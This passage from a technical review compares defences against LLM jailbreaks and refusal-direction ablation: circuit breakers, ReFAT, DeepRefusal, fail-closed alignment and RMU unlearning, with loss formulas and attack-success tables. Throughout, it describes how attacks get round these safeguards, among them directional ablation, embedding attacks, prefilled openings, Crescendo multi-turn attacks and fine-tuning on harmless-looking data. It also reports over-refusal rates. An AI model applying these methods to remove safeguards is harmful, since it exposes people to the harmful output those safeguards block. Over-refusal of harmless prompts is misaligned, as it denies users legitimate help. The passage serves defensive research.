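| 250 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 66.4% |
| 500 | 25.0% | 61.3% | 22.8% |

At training steps 50 and 100, no replayed jailbreak worked, but the model also refused every harmless prompt in the test. At step 250 the model looked almost safe, but two in five attacks made specifically for it succeeded.

Borrowed directions are still useful for the narrower question of whether a later model uses an earlier model's mechanism. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) took a refusal direction from the SFT checkpoint in each of four model families and used it to steer versions that had gone through different kinds of further training. The direction still worked after every kind except amplification forward steering. If the old direction still works, the model has clearly kept the mechanism, but if it stops working, the model's refusal direction may only have rotated. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025)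 handles this well by reporting attacks with transferred and self-extracted directions separately.

Nobody appears to have repeated Abbas and colleagues' full comparison on a newer model, although Yu and colleagues ablated newer models after both kinds of training, with mixed results. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their LAT models, so the comparison could be repeated with targeted LAT without new training.

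## Circuit breakers

Adversarial training still relies on refusal, so an attack that gets past the refusal can obtain the harmful answer. Circuit breakers act after that point. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained models so that harmful text disrupts their activations, whether or not they have refused. As a result, an answer that starts to become harmful usually turns into nonsense.

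### Two datasets and two losses

Zou and colleagues' main technique, representation rerouting, trains a model on two sets of text. The circuit-breaker set contains harmful requests and answers written by a language model without safeguards. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless questions that sound alarming, and training on it protects the model's normal behaviour.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed two adjustments to the training data because it already refused most harmful requests. The researchers added harmful answers with the requests removed, since a visible request might trigger refusal instead of the processing they wanted to disrupt. They also added refusals to the retain set so that training would preserve the existing refusal behaviour.

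Training compares the model with a frozen copy of the original. Write h for the frozen copy's activation at some token and h′ for the activation of the model in training. The two losses are

rerouting loss, on harmful text = max(0, cosine of h and h′)

retain loss, on harmless text = ‖h − h′‖

Suppose h is (3, 4), which has length 5. At the start of training h′ is the same, so the cosine and the loss are both 1. If h′ moves to (4, 3), both fall to (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. At (4, −3) the cosine is (12 − 12) ÷ 25 = 0, so the loss is zero. Negative cosines also count as zero, so the loss doesn't push h′ further towards the opposite direction. The loss is also zero at (8, −6) because the cosine ignores length, so it doesn't limit the length of activations on harmful text. The retain loss penalises changes in both length and direction.

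In this example, the first coordinate rose from 3 to 4 while the cosine fell from 1 to 0. If that coordinate encoded information such as the topic of the text, later layers could still use it. Rerouting disrupts the activation as a whole but doesn't necessarily erase any particular piece of information in it.

At step t of T, the rerouting loss has coefficient α(1 − t/2T) and the retain loss has coefficient αt/2T. Training starts with only the rerouting loss and ends with the two losses weighted equally. The losses apply at layers 10 and 20 of 32, and training changes only the adapters in layers 0 to 20. The later layers keep their original weights and receive activations unlike those they were trained on, which probably explains why the model outputs nonsense. Training takes 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one GPU.

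Removing the request-free answers from the training data raised average attack success on Llama-3 from 2.5% to 5.8%. Leaving refusals out of the retain set lowered it from 2.5% to 0.6%, but the model's score for conversation quality fell from 8.0 to 7.7 out of 10. Training toward a fixed random target, as the related unlearning method RMU does, did not converge on this model.

### Why it should change the internals

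By the end of the prompt, an ordinary chat model has largely settled whether to refuse, and directional ablation interferes with that decision. Rerouting responds to the content of the answer as the model produces it. Zou and colleagues argue that an attacker would have to keep control at every step of the answer. They also argue that the activations behind a harmful answer don't depend on the attack that elicited it, so developers don't have to anticipate particular attacks. If both arguments hold, the model has a second safeguard behind refusal, and ablating the refusal direction should produce nonsense rather than usable harmful answers.

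Some evidence supports the premise that a model still registers harm after an attack suppresses refusal. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) studied models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that jailbreaks suppress one small group of attention heads, while other heads keep carrying features that mark the input as harmful. This fits Zhao and colleagues' distinction between harmfulness and refusal.

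*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) describes circuit breakers as treating refusal as the main safety-relevant representation. That doesn't fit the loss very well, since it acts on harmful text and never uses a refusal direction. The loss doesn't isolate harmfulness either, because it moves the whole activation, including whatever the text's topic and style contribute.

### Activations during a harmful answer

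Zou and colleagues checked the effect on a handful of examples. They supplied the opening of a harmful answer and compared the activations of Llama-3 with and without circuit breakers at each token. The activations changed little at layer 5, as expected, since the losses apply only from layer 10. From layer 10 onwards, the cosine similarity between the two sets of activations dropped sharply while the model was still reading the supplied opening. The activations often became much longer too, which the loss allows but doesn't require. In a second example, the length grew clearly at layer 20 but not at layer 10.

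Mistral-7B behaved similarly, except that when the opening disguised a key word, the change came only after the model had begun to write. The cosines fell slightly, and the activations in later layers grew much larger.

These examples show that training had the intended effect on text similar to the circuit-breaker set. They don't show how reliably the effect occurs, and the researchers did not measure how much of the new activation lies along the refusal direction.

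A separate experiment suggests that much of the protection comes from information the original model already had. Zou and colleagues trained a small classifier on the original model's activations and stopped the answer as soon as the classifier flagged a token as harmful. They set its threshold so that it interfered with ordinary requests about as often as circuit breakers did. Across five tests on Llama-3, average attack success fell from 32.6% to 6.8% with the classifier and to 3.1% with circuit breakers. No attack targeted the classifier directly, so its test was easier. If the weights are public, however, anyone can run the model without the classifier, whereas rerouting is part of the model.

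### Attack success in 2024 and since

The table shows some of Zou and colleagues' original results, as percentages of harmful requests that the model answered. R2D2 is the adversarially trained version of Mistral.

| Test | Mistral-7B | R2D2 | Mistral-7B with circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
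| Attacker starts the answer | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Attack on input embeddings | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Steering of hidden activations | 73.7 | 30.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

General ability hardly changed, with Llama-3's score on school mathematics going from 78.6% to 78.5%. The method also worked on tool use, cutting Llama-3's compliance from 82% to 14% when an attacker forced it to begin with a harmful tool call.

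*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) soon overturned the embedding results. A stronger version of the attack broke both released models on every request, where success meant that at least one of 20 generated answers was harmful. With only one answer per request, the attack succeeded 57.2% of the time on Mistral and 51.7% on Llama-3. It also reached 100% on three models without circuit breakers, so the weakness isn't specific to this defence. The attack requires access to the model's input embeddings, so it is relevant mainly to open models.

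The measured effect of circuit breakers depends on which judge rates the answers. In *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) tried an embedding attack on the same Llama-3 model with 41 requests. The judge from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, rated the attack successful on 90% of them. A judge from StrongREJECT rated it successful on 29%, compared with 90% for the original model. Simko and colleagues think HarmBench's judge relies on how an answer opens and misses nonsense later on. Schwinn and Geisler also used HarmBench's judge, but they found only one false positive when they checked a random sample by hand, so nonsense probably doesn't account for most of their successes.

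Protection against text attacks has held up better. Simko and colleagues tested a newer attack that optimises the wording of the prompt, and found that circuit breakers cut its success rate from 52.5% to 13.8% as scored by HarmBench's judge, and from 40% to 3.8% as scored by StrongREJECT's. They also confirmed that the model's general knowledge and mathematics did not suffer. Unfamiliar formats are harder to defend against. *Beyond Surface Alignment* reports that an attack using code succeeded 46% of the time on Llama-3 with circuit breakers, compared with 87% without them.

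One reason may be that rerouting depends on how harmful text is written as well as on what it means. Simko and colleagues translated 159 harmful examples or changed their capitalisation, then measured how far circuit-breaker training had moved the activations on each version. By cosine distance, activations on the version that moved least shifted on average only 49% as far as those on the original text. Zou and colleagues had already seen a similar limit. When they trained on one category of harm at a time, protection was strongest for categories close to the training data.

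The models also keep the ability to give harmful answers. *TrojanPraise* (2026) fine-tuned the released models on data that looked harmless, and its attack then succeeded 62% of the time on Llama-3 and 78% on Mistral. This data could hardly have taught the models the answers, so the knowledge must have survived circuit-breaker training.

### Harmful answers in long conversations

Zou and colleagues claimed protection only for single-turn conversations. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) tested the same Llama-3 model with Crescendo, a multi-turn attack. Across ten requests, 54.2% of automated attempts succeeded, only slightly fewer than against the original model.

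To find out why, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the circuit-breaker set from the retain set using the activations at each answer token. It was right 99.9% of the time on the circuit-breaker model and 99.7% on the original, so harmfulness is still easy to decode after rerouting. This is expected because the model has to recognise harmful text to reroute it. The accuracy may also be inflated, because the two sets come from different sources and the data was split by token, so parts of one answer could appear in both the training and the test data.

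They then applied the classifier to harmful answers from five successful conversations. It usually marked many more of the answer's tokens as harmful when the input contained only the last exchange than when it also included earlier turns. By the end of the full conversation, the activations were closer to those for harmless text. The answer itself was the same each time, so the context must have made the difference. This counts against Zou and colleagues' assumption that the activations behind a harmful answer don't depend on how someone elicited it. Putting the whole conversation into a single message gave nearly the same result, which suggests the accumulated context matters more than the number of turns.

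Better training data closes much of the gap, but it has a drawback. In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) retrained several defences on Llama-3 with harmful multi-turn conversations.

| Training | Crescendo, attack success | Over-refusal on one test set |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 34% | 14% |
| SFT on refusals | 8% | 57% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 52% |
| X-Boundary | 10% | 29% |

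Circuit breakers did no better than ordinary refusal training at avoiding over-refusal. Lu and colleagues found that activations on harmless text about sensitive subjects had become mixed with those on harmful text, so the model treated both alike. Their method, X-Boundary, adds a loss that separates the two sets of activations. It roughly halved the increase in over-refusal without giving up protection against Crescendo.

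### What happens to the ordinary refusal direction

The training objective does not explicitly remove the refusal direction. In Llama-3, the retain set also keeps activations on refusals close to their original values, so the direction should survive alongside the rerouting. The available evidence from Llama-3 supports this. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, ablating a direction transferred from the original chat model raised attack success on Llama-3 with circuit breakers to 48%, while ablating a direction extracted from the circuit-breaker model itself left it at 1.2%. The self-extracted direction may have been a poor estimate, because rerouting can also change the activations on harmful prompts. In Llama-2, however, ablating the self-extracted direction was more effective than ablating the transferred one.

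The 48% is hard to reconcile with an independent second safeguard, which should have garbled most of those answers. A possible explanation comes from Lu and colleagues, who argue that when the retain set contains refusals, training moves most harmful activations towards the ones the model has when it refuses. Circuit breakers would then partly reuse the old refusal mechanism in the middle of an answer, and ablation at every token could disable it there as well. The nonsense that Zou and colleagues observed fits this explanation poorly, so where the activations move may vary between examples. Measuring their component along the original refusal direction once rerouting begins would help show whether circuit breakers reuse the old mechanism.

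Zou and colleagues' steering test can't settle this question, because it adds a vector of fixed length at only ten layers, and rerouted activations are often so large that the vector has less effect on them.

### Scoring garbled answers

Garbled output makes refusal rates hard to interpret. A garbled answer to a harmful request contains no refusal phrase, so a count of such phrases records it as a failure of the safeguard, even though a judge of harmful content should score it as a success. When Zou and colleagues measured over-refusal, they also used perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is, because a garbled reply to a harmless request contains no apology. By this combined measure, refusals of ordinary requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2% in Llama-3.

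A model that breaks down in mid-sentence arguably hasn't refused. This matters little for misuse, because the safeguard is meant to prevent harmful output. It matters more for ordinary users, who get unexplained nonsense when a harmless request triggers the safeguard. Simko and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Zou and colleagues suggest that a monitor could stop the answer and display a message instead, since rerouting is easy to detect in the activations.

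The objection also matters for studying the mechanism, because if a circuit-breaker model produces nonsense after ablation, the rerouting may have worked or the ablation may have damaged the model. Ablation did cause such damage in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, where ablating one direction in GPT-OSS-20B stopped refusal in 88% of cases, but only by making the output incoherent. The study did not count these as successes.

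*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring an intervention to turn refusal into coherent harmful compliance without comparable damage on harmless prompts. The harmless prompts are especially useful with circuit breakers because, if the same ablation garbles only the harmful answers, rerouting is the more likely cause of the garbling.

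## Training models to refuse with the refusal direction removed

Circuit breakers leave the refusal direction in place and try to stop harmful outputs when refusal fails. Other methods ablate the direction during training and teach the model to refuse without it, so that it can still refuse if an attacker makes the same edit. ReFAT ablates the model's current refusal direction. DeepRefusal ablates one fixed direction at random places in the network, and fail-closed alignment ablates every direction it has found so far.

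### ReFAT

Yu and colleagues developed ReFAT (refusal feature adversarial training) after studying how jailbreaks change activations. Four kinds of jailbreak pushed activations away from refusal along roughly the same direction. When the researchers reset the component along that direction to its usual value on harmful prompts, the jailbreaks mostly stopped working. Ablating this direction therefore seemed to be a way to simulate many attacks at once with little compute.

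Their claim that ablation is also close to the worst possible perturbation has weaker support. They ranked the refusal direction against 99 random directions, but in a space of thousands of dimensions, most random directions would barely affect refusal. A perturbation found by gradient descent would have been a harder comparison.

The training loss has three parts:

ReFAT loss = −p · log P(refusal to a harmful prompt, direction removed) − (1 − p) · log P(refusal to a harmful prompt) − log P(helpful answer to a harmless prompt)

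ReFAT removes the refusal direction from the last three-quarters of the layers during half of its training on harmful prompts (p = 0.5). Training keeps changing the activations, so ReFAT re-estimates the direction every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. Each update needs about 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass, compared with 11 of each for LAT, which has to search for a perturbation.

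As a control, Yu and colleagues trained a model on the same data without ablating the refusal direction during training. The table shows attack success under ablation, as a percentage averaged over three judges.

| Model | Original | Same data, no ablation | Embedding-level adversarial training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53.3 | 50.8 | 36.5 | 10.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 85.6 | 70.0 | 67.2 | 21.1 |
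| Gemma-7B | 92.8 | 44.2 | 64.4 | 18.8 |

A LAT version of Llama-3-8B scored 45.0%. The extra refusal data explains little of ReFAT's gain on Llama-3 but about two-thirds of it on Gemma. The paper does not state whether the researchers estimated a new direction from each trained model for this test.

In sample outputs, the ReFAT model with its refusal direction ablated opened in a friendly tone and then declined. The old direction apparently still influenced how the reply began, while something else produced the refusal. Some jailbreaks succeeded by getting the model to respond in Italian or slang, perhaps because the prompts used to estimate the direction were in standard English.

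It is unclear exactly how ReFAT removes the refusal direction, because the formula subtracts the whole vector r while the text describes removing each activation's component along r. Subtracting r moves the average harmful activation onto the harmless average but keeps the variation between prompts along r, which projection would remove. This difference may matter to anyone reimplementing ReFAT. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) left ReFAT out of their comparison because they found no official code and could not reliably reproduce its results.

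### DeepRefusal

DeepRefusal, the method in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, estimates the refusal direction once, before training, using Arditi and colleagues' selection procedure. Its developers also tried recomputing the direction during training, but the new directions were unstable and often failed to control refusal.

The method selects each layer with probability p, and then each token within a selected layer with probability p. It therefore ablates a share p² of all positions, or a quarter when p = 0.5. It also trains the model to recover after it has begun to comply, by placing the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal:

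DeepRefusal loss = −α · log P(refusal after a harmful opening) − (1 − α) · log P(desired answer to the prompt)

Here α is 0.2, and the random ablation applies to both terms. The second term covers harmless prompts as well as harmful ones.

Results on Llama-3-8B suggest that random ablation is not too easy for the model to get around, even though a layer that escapes ablation can write the missing component back. The concern was that the model would learn to use the old direction more persistently instead of finding another way to refuse. The next table shows attack success at different values of p, with the ablated direction taken from either the original model or the trained model. All figures except p are percentages.

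| p | Positions ablated in training | Transferred direction | Self-extracted direction | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 76.6 | 77.7 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 56.6 | 79.7 | 22.0 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 11.1 | 73.5 | 23.5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 28.5 |
| 0.7 | 49 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 49.5 |

At p = 0.3, the model appears well defended against removal of the old refusal direction, but removing a direction re-estimated from the trained model eliminates most of its refusal, because training had mainly moved the direction. At p = 0.5, removing the re-estimated direction fails too. In Llama-2-7B, however, the direction had still mainly moved at p = 0.5. Attacks using the old direction never succeeded, while those using the re-estimated direction succeeded 36.9% of the time.

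The model in the p = 0 row was trained on the same data and harmful openings but without ablation, so ablation during training accounts for most of the improvement. The openings protect against attackers who write the start of the model's reply. Without the openings, Llama-3-8B still resisted ablation, but these attacks succeeded 83.7% of the time, compared with 0.4% for the full method.

A version that recomputed the direction during training, as ReFAT does, resisted ablation poorly. Attacks that ablated the direction extracted from that model succeeded 75.8% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with Yu and colleagues' 10.4% for ReFAT. The two implementations ablate in different places and use different training data, so the result doesn't show that recomputing the direction is generally a mistake.

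### Fail-closed alignment

Recomputing the direction during training may let a model alternate between refusal mechanisms instead of keeping more than one. Suppose the model can refuse by mechanism A or mechanism B. If training ablates A, the model switches to B. Once the recomputed direction corresponds to B, training ablates B instead, and the model can go back to A.

Coalson and Hong's method closes this loophole by never releasing a direction it has already found. They borrow the term "fail-closed" from security engineering, where it describes a system that denies access when one of its parts breaks. They want refusal to have several independent pathways, so that it survives the loss of any one. The algorithm runs for ten rounds:

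1. Search the current model for a direction r_k that controls refusal, using Wollschläger and colleagues' gradient method.
2. Add r_k to the list of directions from earlier rounds.
3. Fine-tune the model to refuse harmful prompts with the span of the whole list removed at every layer and token. On harmless prompts, remove nothing and keep the model's predictions close to the original's.

The span is the set of all mixtures of the listed directions. If the columns of a matrix Q are perpendicular unit vectors covering the same span, removal is

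x′ = x − QQᵀx

Ablating the directions one after another is equivalent to removing their span only if they are perpendicular. For example, if the activation is (2, 3, 4) and the directions are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), ablating the first direction leaves (0, 3, 4). Ablating the second then leaves (−1.5, 1.5, 4), which again has a component along the first. Removing the span leaves (0, 0, 4).

The loss in round k is

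fail-closed loss = −log P(refusal to a harmful prompt, r₁ to r_k removed) + λ · KL(original model, current model) on harmless prompts

KL divergence measures how much the two models' next-word probabilities differ. λ is 1. The training set has 5,000 harmful prompts and 4,700 harmless ones, 200 of which sound alarming. Coalson and Hong used the model's own refusals and answers as targets, because another model's style could have distracted from the task. For Llama-2-7B, which already refused many harmless prompts, they replaced the KL term with SFT and took some of the answers from Llama-3.

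The method does little to make the directions different from one another. It only requires a new unit-length direction to have a component longer than 0.00001 outside the span of the earlier ones, so a direction almost identical to an earlier one would pass.

### What ablating all ten directions shows

To test for redundancy, Coalson and Hong removed r₁ from Llama-3-8B, then r₁ and r₂ together, and so on up to all ten directions. Removing all ten raised attack success only from 0% to 1%. In a model trained with a variant of the method that ablated only the newest direction in each round, attack success rose from 0% to 97%. Both models had learned several directions that could induce refusal, but only the full method taught the model to refuse with all of them removed.

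This shows that the training worked as intended on new prompts, but the finished model may still have a direction an attacker could use. The model was trained to refuse under almost exactly this ablation. Each round also ends with fine-tuning, so whatever mechanism the last round created was never added to the list.

Removing all ten directions changes the activations little more than removing the first five. On harmful prompts, the first five have average cosines of 0.07 to 0.08 with the activations, compared with at most 0.03 on harmless prompts, while directions six to ten have cosines near zero. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds may encode refusal in nonlinear ways that a search for directions cannot capture. The search may also have found weak directions because it keeps the candidate with the lowest loss, even if that candidate has little effect.

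A model that still refuses after any one known pathway is ablated won't necessarily withstand ablation of a newly estimated refusal direction either. Suppose every harmful prompt shifts a two-dimensional activation by (3, 3), and a shift in either coordinate is enough to trigger refusal. Ablating either coordinate leaves the other working. But the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts is (3, 3), and ablating that one direction removes both signals because they always occur together.

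The model may also have learned to recognise the ablation. Both ReFAT and fail-closed training ablate only on harmful prompts, where the correct answer is always a refusal. Removing a component everywhere leaves an unusual pattern in the activations, and the model could learn to refuse whenever that pattern appears. Coalson and Hong don't report how the model answers harmless prompts with all ten directions removed. If it answered them normally, that would help rule out this explanation.

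In another experiment, less closely tied to the training procedure, they disabled individual neurons that mattered for harmful prompts but not for ordinary ones. Three of the four original models reached 85% attack success with less than an 8% loss of accuracy on general tests. The fail-closed models lost about 19% before attack success first passed 85%. Refusal in the fail-closed models therefore seems to share more of the network with general ability, at least by this method of identifying neurons.

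### New directions from the finished models

A more demanding test is to search the finished model for a new refusal direction and ablate it. The next table combines results from the DeepRefusal and fail-closed papers, given as percentages of harmful requests that the model answered. The DeepRefusal results use a difference-in-means direction extracted from the model itself. In the fail-closed columns, the first figure is for difference in means and the second is for gradient search. A dash means the paper gives no result.

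| Training | Llama-3-8B, DeepRefusal paper | Llama-3-8B, fail-closed paper | Llama-2-7B, DeepRefusal paper | Llama-2-7B, fail-closed paper | Gemma-7B, DeepRefusal paper | Gemma-2-2B, fail-closed paper | Gemma-2-9B, fail-closed paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 92.5 | 92.0 / 93.0 | 90.4 | 66.5 / 63.5 | 78.9 | 91.0 / 93.0 | 60.0 / 44.0 |
| Refusal training | 83.5 | – | 73.3 | – | 77.5 | – | – |
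| Refusal training with harmful openings | 77.7 | 2.0 / 16.0 | 80.6 | 1.0 / 6.5 | 77.4 | 1.5 / 4.5 | 42.5 / 22.5 |
| Embedding-level adversarial training | – | 0.0 / 13.5 | – | 0.0 / 3.5 | – | 0.5 / 1.0 | 0.0 / 25.0 |
| LAT | 91.0 | 51.5 / 23.5 | – | 7.0 / 3.0 | – | 56.5 / 37.0 | 0.0 / 0.5 |
| Circuit breakers | 1.2 | – | 66.0 | – | 39.5 | – | – |
| DeepRefusal | 0.2 | 16.0 / 37.5 | 36.9 | 1.0 / 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 / 22.0 | 9.0 / 6.5 |
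| Fail-closed alignment | – | 0.0 / 17.0 | – | 1.5 / 0.0 | – | 0.0 / 1.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

Fail-closed alignment has the lowest average attack success rate, at 2.5%. But on Llama-3-8B, gradient search still found a direction whose removal succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 1% for removing all ten training directions. The finished model therefore had a direction that was more useful to an attacker than any of those ten.

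An attacker would use whichever direction works better. By that measure, embedding-level adversarial training did slightly better than fail-closed alignment on Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B, although it never ablates the refusal direction. Refusal training with harmful openings also did slightly better on Llama-3-8B, at 16% against 17%. But those two versions of Llama-3 answered only 18% and 26% of harmless questions that sound alarming, and a model that refuses nearly everything suspicious may be harder to stop from refusing. The fail-closed version was about as resistant and answered 92% of those questions.

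The comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from ablating the span, because the fail-closed models went through ten rounds of safety training and the comparison includes no models given the same ten rounds without ablation. Results for the variant that ablated one direction at a time would also have been useful.

Refusal training with harmful openings did much worse on Gemma-2-9B, and Coalson and Hong linked this to a jailbreak that reverses the order of words. The attack reduced the model's activation along its refusal direction by 96.4% and succeeded 82% of the time. Restoring the activation along this direction during generation cut the success rate to zero, while adding a random vector of the same length left it at 80%. This model's refusals depended on a single direction, which a prompt alone could suppress.

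### Why the measurements disagree

Results for the same defence can differ widely between papers. Refusal training with harmful openings left Llama-3-8B 77.7% vulnerable in one paper and at most 16% vulnerable in the other. The training differed between the two papers, which may explain the gap.

The results for LAT are harder to explain. With difference-in-means directions, attack success on the LAT version of Llama-3-8B was 45.0% for Yu and colleagues, 51.5% for Coalson and Hong, 91.0% in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, and 6.8% in *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026). Yu and colleagues and Muhamed and colleagues both tested released LAT models, so new training runs can't explain the difference between their figures. Muhamed and colleagues' attack was not weaker overall, since it succeeded 85.1% of the time on the original Llama-3, compared with 53.3% for Yu and colleagues.

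The results may differ partly because the papers used different ablation methods. Muhamed and colleagues removed a separate direction at each layer, whereas the standard method removes the same direction everywhere. Yu and colleagues set the component along the direction to its average on harmless prompts, because setting it to zero had damaged Llama-3. The tested models may also differ. Muhamed and colleagues' LAT model answered 20.8% of harmless prompts that sound alarming, while the one Yu and colleagues tested answered 98.0%.

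The higher attack success rates are more informative, provided the ablated model remains useful, because one failed attack doesn't rule out a better one. On that basis, LAT gives Llama-3-8B little protection, and DeepRefusal is less secure than its near-zero results suggest.

### An outside comparison of ReFAT, LAT and circuit breakers

Muhamed and colleagues developed a defence based on editing weights and compared it with existing methods on six models. They estimated the attack's directions from each defended model. The table gives average attack success in percent.

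| Model | Original | ReFAT | LAT | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 85.1 | 4.4 | 6.8 | 1.1 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 84.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.7 | 8.4 | 0.0 | 77.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 66.5 | 7.4 | 0.0 | 65.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 86.3 | 57.6 | 4.2 | 35.2 |
| GLM-4-9B | 87.0 | 52.9 | 59.2 | 6.5 |

Several of the low scores come from models that were barely usable. Before any attack, the LAT versions of Yi and Qwen scored 1.00 and 2.35 out of 10 for conversation quality and refused almost every harmless prompt that sounded alarming. Muhamed and colleagues trained the older defences themselves on every model except Llama-3, and they tried only three to five settings for each, so better tuning might have helped.

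ReFAT's 4.4% on Llama-3 has a similar problem. The model's conversation quality fell from 7.37 before the attack to 2.46 after a single ablation. This fits the concern that ReFAT teaches the model to refuse in response to ablation itself, although ablation may also have simply broken the model. Either outcome would hinder an attacker without showing that the model has a second working refusal mechanism.

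The protection also weakened when the attack was repeated. Muhamed and colleagues estimated a new direction after each ablation and removed it along with the earlier ones, for up to eight rounds. The highest attack success rate on Llama-3 was 60% against ReFAT and 75% against circuit breakers. An automated search over weight edits reached 85.3% against ReFAT but only 24.0% against circuit breakers. Muhamed and colleagues didn't test DeepRefusal or fail-closed models. Repeated estimation would be the most informative next test of fail-closed alignment, because the published tests remove only one new direction at a time.

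Models trained with circuit breakers answered fewer harmful requests under a single ablation than with no attack. The rate fell from 11.3% to 1.1% for Llama-3 and from 50.3% to zero for Yi. Ablation should not make a model refuse more, so the lower rates probably reflect degraded answers, caused either by rerouting or by damage from the ablation.

*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) measured refusal itself, with a score that rises as the model refuses more. After ablation with newly estimated directions, Llama-3-8B scored 5.54 with circuit breakers and 5.69 without them. Gemma-2-9B scored about −16.0 either way. The Llama-3 result is compatible with the low attack success, because rerouting can ruin a harmful answer without restoring refusal. On Gemma-2, Muhamed and colleagues also found almost no protection. Their version's other scores were also close to the original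 model's, so the training may have had little effect.

### Jailbreaks, over-refusal and general ability

Coalson and Hong designed their method mainly to resist jailbreak prompts and tested it against six attacks on five models. The table gives averages over the five models. The harmless prompts are 50 questions that sound alarming.

| Training | Jailbreak success | Harmless prompts answered | Conversation quality, out of 10 |
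|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 28.4% | 92.4% | 6.6 |
| Refusal training with harmful openings | 11.1% | 58.8% | 4.9 |
| Embedding-level adversarial training | 4.5% | 46.4% | 5.6 |
| LAT | 2.08% | 61.2% | 5.9 |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 59.6% | 5.8 |
| Fail-closed alignment | 1.64% | 79.6% | 6.3 |

The jailbreak success rate is only 0.44 percentage points lower with fail-closed training than with LAT (adjusted p-value 0.051), and LAT did better on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B. The test covers only variation between prompts, so another training run could change the order. Coalson and Hong used separate jailbreak prompts to choose the best of each model's ten fail-closed checkpoints, which may have given their method a small advantage.

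The difference in over-refusal is larger and more convincing. Even so, fail-closed training made some models answer fewer harmless prompts. The share answered fell from 100% to 76% on Gemma-2-9B and from 72% to 46% on Llama-2-7B. General ability hardly changed, with average accuracy on six tests falling from 63.4% to 62.9%. On Granite-4.1-8B, a newer model from IBM, jailbreaks succeeded 0.7% of the time with DeepRefusal and 1.9% with fail-closed training. But the DeepRefusal version answered only 38% of the harmless prompts that sound alarming, while the fail-closed version answered all of them.

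DeepRefusal's own paper reports a smaller loss on Llama-3-8B. The model's school mathematics score fell from 75.4% to 72.4%, and its conversation quality score fell from 6.9 to 5.9, although ordinary refusal training on the same data alone lowered conversation quality to 6.3. The paper also reports that circuit breakers cut Llama-3's mathematics score to 42.84%. This is probably a copying error, because the paper lists the same mathematics and general-knowledge scores for Mistral with circuit breakers, and Zou and colleagues measured almost no loss.

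Findings also differ on whether ReFAT makes models refuse more harmless prompts. Yu and colleagues found that it left over-refusal unchanged on Llama-3, which still answered 97.6% of harmless prompts that sound alarming. Muhamed and colleagues found that a public ReFAT checkpoint answered 60.4% of such prompts, down from 94.8% for the original model.

Fail-closed training also left Llama-3-8B exposed when an attacker wrote the first few words of its reply. This attack succeeded 83.5% to 87.5% of the time, about as often as it did against DeepRefusal when its developers left harmful openings out of the training. Having several refusal directions evidently didn't make Llama-3-8B reconsider once it had started to comply. On Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5-14B, however, fail-closed training kept the attack's success rate at or below 5.5% without using harmful openings, so the weakness depends on the model.

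## Unlearning and filtered training data

ReFAT, DeepRefusal and fail-closed alignment are designed to keep a model refusing after an attack on its refusal direction. Unlearning and data filtering aim instead to leave the model with no dangerous knowledge to reveal if it stops refusing. Unlearning aims to remove the knowledge from a trained model, while filtering keeps the material out of the training data.

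Even if unlearning or data filtering works, the refusal direction can be as easy to find and ablate as before. The ablated model would comply, but its answers on the removed topic would be wrong or empty, so a fair test has to check whether the answers are correct. These methods protect only against requests that need special knowledge. Writing an abusive message takes no expertise, so refusal is still the only safeguard against requests like that.

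### How RMU works

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduced a test of hazardous knowledge and a method for removing that knowledge from models. The test has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Experts wrote the questions to cover knowledge that is close to dangerous information but not dangerous itself. The method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), fine-tunes a model on a forget set, which contains biology papers and software documents related to the questions, and a retain set, which contains Wikipedia text.

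With h and h′ again standing for the activations of the original model and the model in training, here at one chosen layer, RMU minimises

RMU loss = average of ‖h′ − c·u‖² over tokens of hazardous text + α · average of ‖h′ − h‖² over tokens of ordinary text

Here u is a random unit vector, fixed throughout training, and c sets the target length of the new activations. The weight α controls how strongly training preserves the model's activations on ordinary text. Li and colleagues found that they needed to update only the weights of the chosen layer and the two before it.

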